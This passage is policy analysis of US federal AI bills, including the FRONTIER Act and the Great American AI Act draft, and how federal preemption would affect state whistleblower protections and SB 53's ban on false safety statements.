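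The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. For three years, that draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. Trahan's office said that whistleblower standards "belong" at the federal level and that state attorneys general could enforce them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's protections as covering employees, so the draft may again have left out contractors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its limits on state law would make it harmful overall.

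Senators have discussed a separate bill that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump has suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

Most raters would lose little if Congress overrode only SB 53's whistleblower section, because California lawmakers already removed contractors from it. Losing SB 53's ban on false safety statements would matter more, since that ban can make a falsified grade illegal. General employment laws, such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740, aren't aimed at AI and would probably survive, but workers would have fewer AI violations to report under them. Transparency International U.S. (2025) made this point when it supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but rejected any deal to pass it in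 exchange for overriding state AI laws.

If Congress instead replaced the state rules with equally strong federal ones, a false statement that now breaks only SB 53 would become easier to report under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers violations of federal law but not state law. California's section 1102.5 covers federal violations too.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. Democrats, who have mostly resisted weakening state AI laws, will control both chambers from January. But "less strict" could be hard to apply to whistleblower rules. If California extended SB 53 to contractors, and Congress protected only employees but covered a wider range of dangers, each law would be stricter in one respect. A court might then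 have to decide whether contractors kept their protection under SB 53.
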